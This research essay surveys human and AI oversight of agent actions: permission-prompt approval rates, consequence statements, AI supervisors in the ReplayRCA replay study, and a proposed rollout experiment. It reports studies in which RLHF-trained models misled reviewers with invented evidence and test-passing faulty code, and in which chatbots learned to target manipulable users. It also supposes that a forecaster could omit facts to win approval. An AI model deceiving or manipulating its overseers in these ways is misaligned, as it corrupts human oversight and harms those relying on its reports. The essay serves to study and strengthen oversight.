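Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them.

Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers worked on code with an agent and, without their knowledge, one of the agent's requests was a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. These results are very poor, even considering that Anthropic published them to support an automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and that the testers weren't working on their own projects.

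People seem to scrutinize plans more closely than single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. This is encouraging for approval by rollout, because the manager would read a few plans instead of hundreds of commands. However, a high rejection rate doesn't show that people reject the right plans, and the participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* could hardly tell good plans from bad ones. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* wanted to see an email before it went out, but didn't want any interruptions while the agent searched their files.

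Many approval prompts give people little information for judging an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reported problems partly to user review. In 80 of those 105, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the user's files.

Writing rules in advance might spare people some of these decisions, but in one study, people who did so were worse at blocking actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. They blocked a share of these excessive actions 20 percentage points lower than people who reviewed every action. The study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day in which 7 of its 18 actions were excessive. The rule-writing group first chose "allow",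 "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. In that group, 148 excessive actions went ahead, and people had approved 133 of them when asked.

Spelling out the consequences of a specific action works better. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a statement of consequences cut approvals of unsafe requests from 55% with a conventional prompt to 24%. Another group of 20 people, who got the same facts as a log in time order, approved 32.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having the facts, and the study was too small to show whether the statement added anything. The statement did no better than the log on harms that depended on a chain of several steps, which are a main reason for using rollouts. Both groups approved 7 of 30 such requests.

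Approval of harmless requests also fell, from 92% with the conventional prompt to 86% with the consequence statement, although this could be chance. If both differences are real and 2% of a company's plans are unsafe, then in every 1,000 plans, the consequence statement would stop about six more unsafe ones and block about 57 more good ones.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners monitored agents more or less closely depending on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had. A rollout that predicts low risk may therefore get less scrutiny, even if the prediction is wrong.

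### AI supervisors and irreversible actions

A company could also have another AI model watch for mistakes. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this in a simulated back office where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock. Before every irreversible action, a supervising model saw the run so far and let the action go ahead or replaced it with another. It could step in only once per run and didn't know how the run would end. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success.

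Because the simulation is deterministic, Canale and Soulis could restore the exact state before an intervention. From that state, they let the agent continue five times after the supervisor's action and five times after its own original action. The supervisor's effect is the difference between the two success rates. For example, if the agent succeeds four times out of five after the supervisor's action and once out of five after its own, the effect is 60 percentage points.

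They also showed models the complete record of each failed run, told them that it had failed, and asked for one correction.

| Supervisor | Effect on failing runs, live | Effect on the same runs, in hindsight | Successful runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 points | 47.1 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 points | Not tested | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 points | 32.3 points | 1 of 25 |
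| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 points | 37.1 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 points | 45.2 points | 3 of 25 |

Every supervisor stepped in on at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, but they had more trouble choosing the right moment and the right correction. GPT-6.1 Sol repaired failures well in hindsight but was the weakest live supervisor. It often stepped in early and made the agent read a document, after which the agent could still make its original mistake.

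No people took part, so these results can't predict how often a manager would step in correctly. A run contained about 17 irreversible actions on average, and a person checking them all might tire, as Anthropic's testers apparently did. Most of the runs were failing, whereas most of a manager's decisions will concern harmless plans. The supervisors also read a record of what had happened so far rather than a forecast, and the agents were making honest mistakes, not hiding anything. The difference between hindsight and foresight might carry over to people, though only GPT-6.1 Sol showed it clearly. If it does, a company shouldn't choose its approvers just because they are good at analysing past outages.

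### Training that rewards persuasion

Reviewers' mistakes do more damage when developers train a model on the reviewers' judgements. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) studied this effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training on human ratings. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer about a long text, or a program it had written, was correct. RLHF made the models' work more convincing but not more often correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the programs.

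Although nobody had set out to teach them this, the trained models backed up wrong answers with invented or selective evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the tests people tried. Wen and colleagues found that a method for detecting deliberately deceptive models from their internal activity did not work on these unintended errors.

Later work found similar effects. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else. Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot, which made false claims about televisions, is another example.

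A forecaster trained on the manager's approvals would be under the same pressure. Even without a false number, a forecast that stops on Sunday evening or leaves out the 1,400 queued transactions may win approval more often than a complete one, and training would reinforce the omission. Keeping whichever forecasting service gets the most plans approved would have a similar effect.

Suppose 20% of the proposed plans are bad, and the manager approves 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Then about 8% of the plans she approves are bad. If training raised her approval of bad plans by 24 percentage points, as it did for wrong answers about the texts, that share would rise to 13%. Her overall approval rate would also rise, from 78% to about 83%, and the company might conclude that its agent was proposing better plans.

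Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from what its automatic checker reads, so that the agent can't talk the checker into a bad decision. A company that uses approval by rollout can't take the same precaution if the agent writes the forecast, because the manager needs to read the forecast.

### The experiment that is missing

No one appears to have published an experiment in which people approve or reject agents' plans based on predicted rollouts that vary in accuracy or honesty. He and Lim proposed showing people simulated futures but did not test this with participants. Hossain and colleagues' consequence statements were based on past events and were always correct.

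Researchers could base such an experiment on Canale and Soulis's replay method. In a simulated office that can return to any earlier state, they could carry out every plan many times, including the plans that people reject, to learn each plan's real risks. They could then assign reviewers at random to four groups.

| What reviewers see | What the group adds |
|---|---|
| The plan alone | A baseline |
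| The plan and an accurate rollout | The benefit of reliable foresight |
| The plan and a rollout with a world model's ordinary errors | The harm from innocent mistakes |
| The plan and a rollout from a forecaster trained on other reviewers' approvals | The harm from persuasion |

The two inaccurate kinds of rollout should be equally far from the truth on average. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether persuasion did more harm than ordinary error. Some of the accurate rollouts should leave out a decisive fact, such as that the plan turns off a monitoring service, to test whether reviewers ask about it. Researchers would need to count both the bad plans reviewers approve and the good plans they reject, since a reviewer could avoid approving any bad plans by rejecting everything.

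For the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 24% and 32.5% in Hossain and colleagues' study, each group would have to judge about 460 bad plans, nearly four times as many as in that study. The number would be higher if each person judged several, because one person's decisions tend to be alike. Bad plans should also be rare, as they are in ordinary work. If one plan in twenty were bad, each group would have to make more than 9,000 decisions. A company whose staff already review thousands of plans could collect that many by mixing test plans in with the real ones, provided it made sure that the agent never carried out a test plan.
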